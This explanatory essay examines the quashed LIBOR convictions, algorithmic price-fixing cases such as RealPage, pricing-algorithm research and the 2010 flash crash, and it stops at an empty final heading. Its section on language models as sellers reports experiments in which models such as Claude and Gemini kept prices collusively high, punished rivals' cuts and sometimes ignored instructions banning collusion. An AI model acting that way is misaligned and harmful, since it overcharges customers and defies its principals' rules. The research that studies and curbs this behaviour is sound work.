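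Suppose a submitter's information puts his bank's cost of borrowing somewhere between 5.28 and 5.32 per cent. He would normally submit 5.30, but a trader at his bank wants a low rate, so he submits 5.28. On the trial judge's view, he has been dishonest because he took the trader's wishes into account.

An American appeal court took a different view in January 2022, when it reversed the 2018 jury convictions of Connolly and another former Deutsche Bank trader, Gavin Black. Cogman (2025), in *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR And EURIBOR Convictions*, explains that the court rejected the idea of "one true rate". A figure within the range that the bank could legitimately have submitted was not false, even if someone chose it to help a trader, so the submitter at 5.28 said nothing untrue.

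This ruling reopened the British cases. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which refers possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, had been inclined to reject Hayes's application. But in 2023 it referred his conviction to the Court of Appeal, along with that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader whom a second jury had convicted over EURIBOR by ten votes to two. The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals in 2024. It found no merit in the complaint about the judge's directions to the jury, and added that five of its own earlier decisions had already treated the argument as wrong.

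In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Leggatt reasoned that a submission was a statement of opinion, and its honesty depended on whether the submitter really held that opinion. The jury should have decided that question of fact, but the judge had answered it for them. Jurors might well treat a trader's request as a sign that the submitter did not believe his own figure, but the law could not require them to. A jury would therefore have to decide whether the submitter at 5.28 honestly thought his bank could borrow at that rate. If he had submitted 5.20, knowing that no one would lend to the bank at so low a rate, he would have been lying on any of these views.

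The British test depends on what the submitter believed and the American test on which rates were available, so the two could give different results for the same submission. In the Connolly emails, the submitter first thought the figure was "looking like 29", then went in half a hundredth of a point higher as a favour. The bank could quite possibly have borrowed at either rate, but a British jury might still ask whether he had changed his mind between the two emails.

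Leggatt also criticised the charges. The SFO had alleged that the submissions Hayes procured were false or misleading because he intended them to help his trading. But a wish to help one's trading is a motive for lying and does not make a statement false, any more than a salesman's commission makes his description of a car untrue. Leggatt thought the courts might have avoided the confusion if the SFO had specified exactly what was false about the submissions.

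He nevertheless found "ample evidence" in both cases on which a properly directed jury could have convicted. The Court quashed the convictions because the trials had been unfair.

### October 2026

Judges in the later trials had given juries the same or very similar directions. In August 2025 the SFO accepted that five more convictions might be unsafe, the term English courts use for a conviction that cannot stand. It did not oppose the appeals, and on 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham, all formerly of Barclays. The longest of their sentences was Moryoussef's, at eight years (CCRC, 2026). The CCRC's chair said that nothing distinguished their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo.

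Two days later the court quashed a sixth conviction, that of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader. His case is harder to interpret because he had pleaded guilty in 2018 to rigging EURIBOR, so no jury had been wrongly directed about him. The SFO considered his conviction safe and opposed the appeal. Bittar argued that he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*). The judges said they would give their reasons later.

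By 2018 the Court of Appeal had twice upheld the approach taken at Hayes's trial. A trader who knew he had asked for helpful figures would have concluded that he had no defence, and a guilty plea usually earns a shorter sentence. This may explain why the court quashed Bittar's conviction despite his guilty plea, though it may have had other reasons. Arab News' *London court quashes rate-rigging conviction of ex-Deutsche Bank trader Bittar* notes that he was the first person to overturn a LIBOR or EURIBOR conviction after admitting guilt.

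That leaves Peter Johnson, a former senior banker at Barclays. Ridley's *Former Barclays banker pleaded guilty to Libor rigging* reports that he pleaded guilty in October 2014 to conspiring to manipulate LIBOR, the first such plea in Britain, and that a court order kept the plea secret until 2016. The SFO regards his conviction as safe too. His lawyer, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Christian Bittar has conviction for rigging interest rates quashed*, says Johnson has filed provisional grounds of appeal. Bittar's success must encourage him, but Johnson pleaded guilty ten months before the Hayes verdict, so he cannot blame his plea on the appeal rulings that followed it.

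### Unsafe convictions and what they leave standing

Rose and Bushnell (2025), in *Lessons from Supreme Court LIBOR EURIBOR verdict*, write that Hayes and Palombo "are now innocent men again". Rose represented Palombo, so he is not a neutral source, but the statement is legally correct. The law presumes people innocent until a court properly convicts them, and neither man's conviction still stands.

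The Supreme Court quashed the traders' convictions because the juries had answered the wrong question, not because it found that the traders had done nothing wrong. No jury has since answered the right question. A retrial could have settled the matter, but the Serious Fraud Office decided not to seek one, partly because the men had already served their sentences, according to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). That decision seems reasonable, but it leaves the factual question permanently unresolved. Anyone who cites the quashed convictions as proof that the traders behaved honestly is claiming more than the judges did, and so is anyone who treats "ample evidence" as a guilty verdict.

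The 11 acquittals are different because juries heard the evidence and were not persuaded, even though they were working under a view of the law that favoured the prosecution. Prosecutors had named 25 people as Hayes's fellow conspirators and tried six of them, all brokers. The jury acquitted all six on what Ridley calls much the same evidence.

The regulators' findings against the banks also stand. The Supreme Court was not reviewing the fines, and a regulator can fine a bank without a jury convicting any particular employee. Conduct can breach a regulator's rules, or cheat the people on the other side of a trade, without being a crime. In 2016, for example, prosecutors in Frankfurt decided that rigging EURIBOR, even if it had happened as alleged, had not been a criminal offence under German law at the time.

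### The sixteen-bank theory

The main test of the lowballing accusation was a civil case in New York. Investors began suing in 2011, claiming that from 2007 all sixteen banks on the dollar panel had conspired to report low borrowing costs. On 25 September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled for the banks without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *BofA, JPMorgan Get Wins in Long-Running Libor-Rigging Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she found the investors' evidence of a conspiracy insufficient.

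Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented Deutsche Bank, gives a fuller account, which favours the winning side. The banks had handed over nearly 3.8 million documents and more than 93,000 audio files, and the investors had questioned 62 current and former employees. According to the firm, the investors had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and relied on testimony from two people at two of the sixteen banks. The judge called the alleged conspiracy "economically senseless", which under American antitrust law meant that the investors needed stronger evidence than usual. She also held that they had not shown that the rate was lower than it would otherwise have been. Their experts had failed to allow for the financial crisis, and the messages about low submissions were too infrequent to support a claim of persistent suppression.

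The theory understandably looked odd, because a bank that wants to seem stronger than its rivals gains little by helping them seem strong too. The investors answered that the banks also wanted to avoid standing out, which a group can do best by moving together. But the banks hardly needed to conspire to do that, because the data service Bloomberg carried each bank's individual submissions. A treasurer could see what the others had reported the day before and avoid submitting a much higher rate.

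If sixteen treasurers all do that, the result can look like a conspiracy, though it would be an emergent failure. So Leggatt's remark that some banks deliberately understated their costs is compatible with Buchwald's ruling that nobody had produced enough evidence of a sixteen-bank plan. A bank that lied on its own would still be a culprit. After 14 years of litigation, nobody has proved how far lowballing moved the dollar rate, or whether it moved it at all.

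The New York ruling does not affect whether Connolly's traders, or anyone else's, asked for favours. A trader's request concerns one rate on one day, and two people can arrange the favour without any other bank knowing.

### What the investigations achieved

If investigators had lacked the power to demand emails and recordings, outsiders might still be arguing about the price of default insurance. The investigations showed how people influenced the rate, including through brokers, whom no analysis of submissions would have identified. These findings are the strongest argument for having pursued individuals, and that argument holds regardless of what the courts later said about the verdicts.

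The fines were large, but their size is not evidence that anyone behaved better afterwards. The scandal probably also hastened reform. In 2012 Parliament made it an offence to make a false or misleading statement when setting a benchmark, which no law had specifically covered when Hayes was trading. Lawyers told the Barclays jury in 2016 that the rules for LIBOR had become clear only in 2013. It is hard to know how much of this reform would have happened without the scandal, since the financial crisis had already exposed the rate's weaknesses.

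Four unfair trials, at which juries convicted seven people, weigh against these gains. The CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions* records that Hayes spent five and a half years in prison. He waited almost ten years from his conviction for a court to accept a point his lawyers had made in his first appeal. Leggatt opened his judgment by saying that the history raised concerns about how well the criminal appeal system confronts legal error. The SFO also had trouble with its expert witness on banking, whom it paid more than £400,000 and who testified in four of the trials. The Court of Appeal called his involvement "an embarrassing debacle" for the agency, but held that it had not affected the outcome of Pabon's case.

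Some also doubted that the SFO was prosecuting the right people. Ridley reported in 2016 that the Barclays traders were relatively junior, that the financial regulator had dropped similar cases against others, and that prosecutors had neither produced victims nor quantified the losses. David Corker, a London lawyer, told her that the cases centred on conduct that was widely condoned or encouraged in a poorly regulated system. Hayes and Palombo claimed that the authorities had prosecuted them for normal commercial practice to appease public anger at the banks.

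Rakoff complained that after the financial crisis, the United States made companies pay but let individuals go free. In the LIBOR case, Britain did send some individuals to prison, but they were fairly junior, which is surely not what he wanted. The banks paid there too. He also recommended securing one participant's cooperation and working upwards, but that approach achieved little here. Hayes talked for 82 hours and then withdrew his cooperation, and the brokers whom the SFO accused of helping him went free.

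None of this means the SFO should have left the traders alone. Leggatt's criticisms suggest a better case it could have brought on the same messages. It would have had to specify which belief a submitter was pretending to hold and leave the jury to decide whether he actually held it. Some defendants who went to prison might have gone free, but any convictions would have been much more likely to stand.

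### Why the rate itself had to go

Even if every trial had been fair and every dishonest trader had left the industry, banks would still have had to estimate rates for loans that hardly anyone was making. Michaud and Upper looked at an electronic platform that handled about a fifth of unsecured euro lending between banks. Fewer than 1 per cent of its transactions were for three months, and almost 80 per cent were overnight. Submitters therefore often had to rely mostly on judgement when estimating three-month rates.

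Anyone making that judgement had reasons to skew it. The banks that supplied the figures also held contracts whose value depended on the result. Mathew, one of the men whose convictions were overturned in October 2026, had been both a LIBOR submitter and a junior trader. Each bank's figure also affected how sound the bank looked, which mattered most in a crisis, when accurate figures were hardest to obtain.

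The rate's reliance on opinion made it easy to manipulate and made the manipulation hard to prosecute. It is difficult to prove that a figure was false when several different figures would have been true. The 2012 offence has the same difficulty because it still requires a false or misleading statement. Jenner & Block expect that prosecutors would have to show that a submission fell outside any reasonable range, not just that a commercial motive influenced a choice within it. So a trader who asked only for small changes to a submission would have faced little risk of conviction.

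Firmer rules could have required banks to seat submitters away from traders, forbid the two groups to talk to each other, and record their calls. This would probably have stopped most requests of the kind Connolly made, but it would not have affected lowballing, which needs no contact with a trader, or supplied the missing three-month loans.

The last LIBOR rates ended in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), although EURIBOR is still in operation. The main replacements for dollars and sterling are calculated from actual overnight loans. A trader who wants to move one of these rates can no longer ask a colleague for a slightly different number, and has to borrow or lend real money at a bad price.

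## Pricing algorithms: independent learning or a shared plan

Nasdaq dealers complained by telephone and LIBOR traders asked for favours in emails, so investigators had evidence to find. Sellers who let software set their prices may leave none. Suppose every hotel in a town raises its rates by a fifth. The owners may have agreed on the increase over dinner and set their software to match. They may all follow the recommendations of one vendor, which can see every hotel's bookings. Or each hotel may run its own program, and the programs may have learned separately that undercutting doesn't pay. Guests pay the same in all three cases, but owners who agreed on the increase are culprits, the vendor may be one, and if the programs learned separately there may be no culprit.

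### Poster sellers who put their agreement into code

In April 2015 David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster company, agreed to plead guilty to price fixing. According to the Justice Department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, he and rival sellers on Amazon Marketplace agreed on the prices of certain posters from about September 2013 to January 2014. They then wrote code that made their pricing software keep to the agreement. Topkins accepted a $20,000 fine and promised to cooperate. PYMNTS reported that Trod Ltd, a seller based in Birmingham, England, later pleaded guilty too.

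According to the law firm Cadwalader, the sellers used commercially available programs that look up competitors' prices and apply whatever rule the seller has chosen. A seller who wants to compete might choose "a penny less than the cheapest rival", and two sellers with that rule would quickly drive the price down. Action against the software's maker would therefore have targeted the wrong party, because the people who chose the rules were the ones coordinating prices.

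This was the Department's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce. The precedent is a warning to sellers that they can't escape liability for an agreement by having a program carry it out. But the case rested on an agreement between people, which Topkins admitted, so it is little help to prosecutors where rivals never communicated.

### RealPage and its landlords

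RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment blocks in the United States. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the allegations. Two of RealPage's products collected confidential data from landlords' systems, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage ran. The Department alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was meant to align their prices.

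Suppose a landlord has 20 empty flats and doesn't know how the building across the street is doing. He would probably lower his rents to fill them. But if his software has access to the other building's leases, and they show it is filling up at $2,100 a month, the software can recommend that he hold out for a similar rent. He would then be using a competitor's private information, even if the two landlords had never spoken.

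RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and said in a statement that it helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions" (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). This defence is reasonable up to a point. Landlords can take advice without conspiring, and if each decides for himself whether to charge the recommended rent, it is harder to say that they agreed on anything.

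Independent decisions can still add up to coordination, however. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025), 129 people played a market game in groups of three. Each player acted as a firm and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds, and the price fell as total output rose. Under competition, each firm would make 24.75 units and sell them at 25.75. If all three cut back to 16.5 units, the price would rise to 50.50 and each would earn a third more. In some groups, an algorithm gave each player private advice that the researchers had lowered by 8.25 units, the difference between the two outputs. Those players kept producing less than they would under competition and earned more, though nobody had told them the advice was biased. Landlords know their market better than volunteers in a 20-minute game, so they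 might notice biased advice sooner, but they would also have less reason to complain about it.

Rebholz and colleagues cite RealPage as an alleged case of "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which a central firm, the hub, coordinates others that need not deal with one another. RealPage's settlement with the Department, filed on 24 November 2025, regulates what the hub can do:

- When it calculates a rent, the software can use only public data and the owner's own confidential data, with narrow exceptions.
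- RealPage can still train its models on other landlords' confidential data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Earlier government guidance, since withdrawn, had treated three months as old enough, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.
- Its existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on rent decreases must be matched by an equal limit on increases.
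- RealPage must stop surveying landlords for confidential data, accept a court-appointed monitor for three years, and help the Department in its case against the landlords.

Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, called the settlement a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing (Common Dreams). He is right that landlords who all follow one model could still raise or lower rents together. But any landlord can look up advertised rents, and a ban on software that does so would also apply to landlords who want to undercut their neighbours.

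A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement covers only the federal claims, but RealPage argued that it left the states with nothing to sue over. In September the states asked the court to reject that argument (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

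Renters had also brought a separate class action in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 the judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, which deny breaking the law, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. Realtid also reports that the case against RealPage continues. The order quoted in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) dismisses the claims only against the defendants who settled, although the headline suggests that the whole case ended. None of these settlements resolved whether RealPage or the landlords had broken the law.

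### How a program learns to punish

De Bijl's ice cream sellers keep their prices high because each expects the other to respond to a cut. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can end up doing the same without being instructed to cooperate. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, dates modern research on the subject from their experiment.

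Their programs used a method called Q-learning, which works with a table. Each row stands for a situation, such as "both sellers charged the high price yesterday", and each column for a price the program could charge next. The entry where they meet is an estimate of all the profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry in its row, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. After each round it corrects the entry it has just used:

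new entry = old entry + α × (profit just earned + γ × best entry in the next row − old entry)

The learning rate, α, sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much the future counts.

The ice cream sellers' invented profits (150 a day each at the high price, 100 at the low one, 220 for a day of undercutting) show how the table comes to reflect punishment. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. Charging the high price forever is worth 150 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,500. A program that hasn't yet faced retaliation values a one-day price cut at 220 + 0.9 × 1,500, or 1,570, so it keeps cutting.

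The other program is learning too. Its high price earns very little on days when its rival charges the low price, so it starts to respond to cuts by lowering its own price. Suppose both then stay low for two days before random experiments and the better profits from the high price bring them back to it. The position on the day after a cut is now worth 100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.81 × 1,500, or 1,405. The cut itself is then worth 220 + 0.9 × 1,405, or about 1,485, which is less than 1,500. Each attempt moves the entry for cutting a tenth of the way towards 1,485. If nothing else in the table changes, the entry drops below 1,500 after 17 attempts, and from then on the program cuts its price only when it experiments.

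Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for this kind of punishment. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the copy with the original. When both sellers were Q-learning programs, the rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, which left the program that cut first worse off. A seller that cared only about current profit would have cut its price by less than half as much as the first program did.

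The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied places with only two competing stations. In their 2020 working paper, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. Lee reports the same pattern from the version published in 2024, but without the figure. Assad and her co-authors had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Two stations may also have bought from the same supplier, which could have acted as a hub and caused the higher margins.

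### High prices by mistake

Some of these results may not involve punishment. Lee cites Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, who trace seemingly collusive prices to programs that explored too little. A program might try a low price three times, be undercut by chance each time, record a poor result and rarely try that price again. If its rival makes the same mistake, both charge high prices even though either could gain by undercutting the other.

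Tran and Yu found something similar in a simulated share market, where colluding means trading less aggressively. Q-learning traders went 86 per cent of the way from the competitive outcome to that of a cartel. Yet when the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the one that deviated made money. Random noise had made aggressive orders look unprofitable early on, so the programs had stopped placing them. The effect disappears if the programs also learn from what their other options would have earned.

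Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedy differs. If the high price is a mistake, a better program will learn that undercutting is profitable and lower the price, but it will leave the price where it is if rivals punish cuts.

### Do designers have to collude?

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, argue that pricing programs produce high prices only when their designers choose the settings jointly. They gave two designers control of the learning rate, the discount factor and the share of random experiments, with ten possible values for each. Each designer therefore had 1,000 combinations, and they simulated each of the million possible pairs 40 times. In all but one pair, at least one designer could gain by switching to other settings. With that pair, both programs chose a random price more than a quarter of the time,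 and prices fluctuated at a level only slightly above the competitive one.

The two sellers typically earned the most combined profit when one program learned fast and experimented a lot while the other learned slowly and experimented little. A designer seeking only his own profit would have switched to different settings. Carissimo and colleagues also object that earlier experiments, including Calvano's, judged programs only after they had finished learning, which ignores the money a real shop loses on every bad price it tries. They conclude that steady high prices may be evidence of collusion between designers, and that regulators could test for it statistically.

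If they are right, many cases that appear structural have culprits. But they count two designers as colluding explicitly whenever their settings raise both profits and are not each designer's best reply to the other's. Explicit collusion usually requires communication or agreement. Two firms may share settings because both copied them from a textbook, and few firms could run 40 million simulations to find their best reply. The simulated market was also very simple, with seven possible prices and every customer buying from the cheapest seller. The argument is more convincing when one party chooses the settings for everyone, such as a platform that supplies pricing tools to its sellers.

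### Language models as sellers

Researchers have since replaced Q-learning programs with language models told in plain words to maximise profit. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two such agents could sustain high prices, but that many differences between the agents weakened the effect. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

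| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee's experiment suggests that a variety of software does not protect customers. He tested cheap models from four companies in a market of four sellers, using 11 combinations. When all four sellers used the same model, those using Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, those using Gemini 72 per cent and those using DeepSeek 24 per cent. Those using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they drove customers away. Mixing the models did not, on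 average, reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to be more collusive than single-model markets for the same models. Lee's findings are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, who varied the agents' goals, data and type of algorithm, whereas Lee varied only the maker of the model.

Lee also found that Gemini earned less in mixed markets than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. An authority that pursued the first seller to raise its price could therefore target one that gained relatively little.

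A single seller may be able to disrupt the arrangement by leaving it. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) model a market in which one seller goes back to pricing by hand, using a simple rule that does about as well as the best fixed price. If there are ten sellers and the one who leaves earned no more than the median, the average market price can't stay above about a third of the maximum. But if the remaining agents can detect the departure and adapt, the price can remain high.

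In Tran and Yu's test, language models seldom defended a high price. Of nine models that set prices on instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Others mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never carried them out. An investigator who treated those responses like the Nasdaq recordings would be misled.

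Small models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to charge high prices and never to punish. Models trained against a rival that cheated by cutting its price learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each kind with a copy of itself, both typically charged about twice their costs and made the same profits, so no one could have told them apart from price data alone. Only the cut-matching pairs could enforce that price, and they did so in four of nine training runs.

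These were mostly small, cheap or older models, and stronger ones may find it easier to collude or to avoid it.

### Rules for sellers who never agreed

Conspirators like Topkins should be prosecuted, because their agreement causes the high price and punishing it deters others. A vendor that pools rivals' confidential data should face limits on what its product can do. If separate programs have learned to charge high prices on their own, there is no agreement to prosecute and no shared service to restrict, so only new rules will help.

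It is hard to write good laws on pricing algorithms. California and New York have recently passed some, which Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, interpret as attempts to stop programs from communicating even implicitly. They consider this misguided. They prove that for a broad class of learning programs, there are markets in which the programs can't avoid generating useful information about one another, even if each has access only to its own results. A rule against all such information would therefore forbid learning. Their proof doesn't count against a ban on pooling confidential data, because programs can learn without it.

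Hartline and other colleagues have proposed auditing each seller's record instead. Suppose a program charged 12 in a hundred rounds but would have earned more by charging 11 each time, given its rivals' prices. The seller would have to explain the lost profit or fix the program. The audit needs no proof of intent, and it would also catch programs that overcharge by mistake.

A rule also needs enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which pairs of language models chose how much to produce. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it, but a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6 per cent of runs. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so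 a written ban may work on some models.

### Why sue the hub

Renters sued about 50 large apartment companies as well as RealPage, and authorities have been settling with landlords one at a time. In June 2026, for example, LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Atkins, 2026, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Each settlement changes the behaviour of one landlord, and even if that landlord gives up the software, the others still receive recommendations based on one another's leases. The judgment against RealPage changes the product for all its users.

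A case against the vendor, as the hub, may also be easier to prove. A landlord may see little beyond his own recommendation, like the players who didn't know that their advice was biased. The vendor designed the guardrails and knows whose data went into each recommended rent. RealPage must now help the government against the landlords, so prosecutors can work outwards from the vendor instead of upwards from a junior participant, the approach Rakoff recommends.

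The obvious danger is that landlords could move to another vendor that offers what RealPage no longer can. The Department alleged that RealPage's huge store of data had kept competitors out, which would make it a keystone actor, one whose removal changes a market more than its share of the activity would suggest. A newcomer could build a similar store given time, so cases against large users are still worthwhile. The judgment proposed for Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, bars it from using any pricing software that relies on competitors' sensitive data, whoever sells it (Federal Register (2025)). RealPage has been under its own restrictions only since November 2025, so it is too early to judge their effect on rents.

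Suing a vendor makes sense only if sellers coordinate through its product, which was not true of the poster sellers' software. If many sellers come to rely on the same few language models, however, the models' developers could become hubs without intending to. Lee's results suggest that how far prices rise depends heavily on the model. A developer that corrected its model's tendency to raise prices could lower them in many markets at once, without anyone first having to prove that it had done anything wrong.

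## The 2010 flash crash and the November 2026 outages: suspects who explain little

Trading programs react to one another much as pricing programs do, but within thousandths of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main futures contract on US shares lost more than 5 per cent of its value in under five minutes, then recovered most of it within the next 15 minutes. Five years later, police arrested a trader in west London who had been cheating in that market that day. He admitted the cheating, but it probably had little to do with the crash. When several large American computer systems failed within a week in November 2026, people suspected hackers or a rogue AI, but investigators have so far found no evidence of either.

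### How the market fell

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash started in E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2.30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

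At 2.32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

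But volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much, bought some of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, often to one another. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, though no new buyer has arrived. In 14 seconds just after 2.45, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. By then the standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million.

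At 28 seconds past 2.45, the exchange's software stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose. The fund's program kept running and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause.

Individual shares took longer to settle. Many firms that normally quote prices had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so some sellers found only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 earlier that day, briefly sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. Each program had acted fairly sensibly for its owner, and much of the crash came from the way the programs interacted.

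### Navinder Sarao's false orders

The regulators' report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow. British police arrested him there in April 2015 at the request of the United States, which accused him of spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade on them. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might place large sell orders just above the current price. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the sell orders.

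Prosecutors said that on 6 May 2010 Sarao's false orders were worth up to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell E-minis. His program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times to keep them near the market price without trading. The CFTC alleged that he was significantly responsible for an imbalance between sellers and buyers that was one of the conditions that led to the crash. The newspapers' nickname for him, the "flash crash trader", suggested a larger role.

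In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. Neither charge required prosecutors to prove he caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a London prison. Prosecutors had asked for leniency, citing his extensive cooperation and his autism.

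### Guilty of spoofing, but of the crash?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined another suspect, high-frequency traders, in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. They used account-level records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, and classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 traded during the crash much as they had on the calmer days. They did not start the fall, but they were not willing to hold enough contracts to stop it.

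Trade records cannot show whether Sarao helped cause the crash, because they leave out orders cancelled before they were filled. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) therefore examined the whole order book, including cancelled orders, to the millisecond. They concluded that the state of the market and the way the fund sold its contracts were enough to explain the crash. In their view, Sarao's spoofing did not cause the crash, and he could not have foreseen one as a result of it.

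The timing also counts in Sarao's favour, because he switched off his spoofing program at about 2.40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. He had also spoofed on hundreds of other days without a crash. Neither point clears him completely. Two hours of false selling pressure might have discouraged some buyers for longer than a minute, and spoofing that causes no crash on most days can still help cause one when the market is fragile. But even if Sarao hadn't traded that day, the fund would still have been selling $4.1 billion of contracts into a thin market. His spoofing would probably have passed unnoticed again if the fund hadn't been selling.

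The fund's sale also explains only part of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found that traders who normally keep the price of E-minis in line with an exchange-traded fund tracking the same index had largely stopped doing so before the worst of the fall. This left fewer buyers for a sale that the whole market might have absorbed.

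Sarao could be entirely guilty of spoofing, given what he did and intended, and still have added almost nothing to the crash, because his effect on it depended on what else was happening.

### Spoofing cases and trading pauses

Prosecuting Sarao was still reasonable. Spoofing takes money from other traders on ordinary days, and the CFTC estimated that he made roughly $40 million from it over about five years. The law was also clearer than it was for LIBOR. Congress made spoofing a specific offence in July 2010, and a jury convicted another trader, Michael Coscia, of it in 2015. An appeal court upheld that conviction in 2017, so the precedent did not depend on Sarao's case.

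Deterrence is harder to show. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and government bond futures that, according to the CFTC, had continued from 2008 into 2016. Some of the bank's traders evidently carried on after Sarao's arrest. Later cases show that the authorities were looking harder, but not whether spoofing became more or less common. Sarao's cooperation had mixed results. He testified against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for him, but the trial ended in 2019 without a conviction and prosecutors dropped the case.

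Trading pauses are a more promising way to prevent another crash because they work regardless of who is selling or why. A month after the crash, US exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began replacing these pauses with moving price limits, which block trades too far from the recent average price and should prevent anyone from selling Accenture shares for a cent.

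Trading pauses have drawbacks, though. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening, SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value a fund when they could not trade the shares inside it. Pauses also don't punish spoofers or return anyone's money. Regulators introduced the first pauses nearly five years before they charged Sarao. That was fortunate, because they might have felt less need to change anything else if they had found him in the first week after the crash.

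### Six days in November 2026

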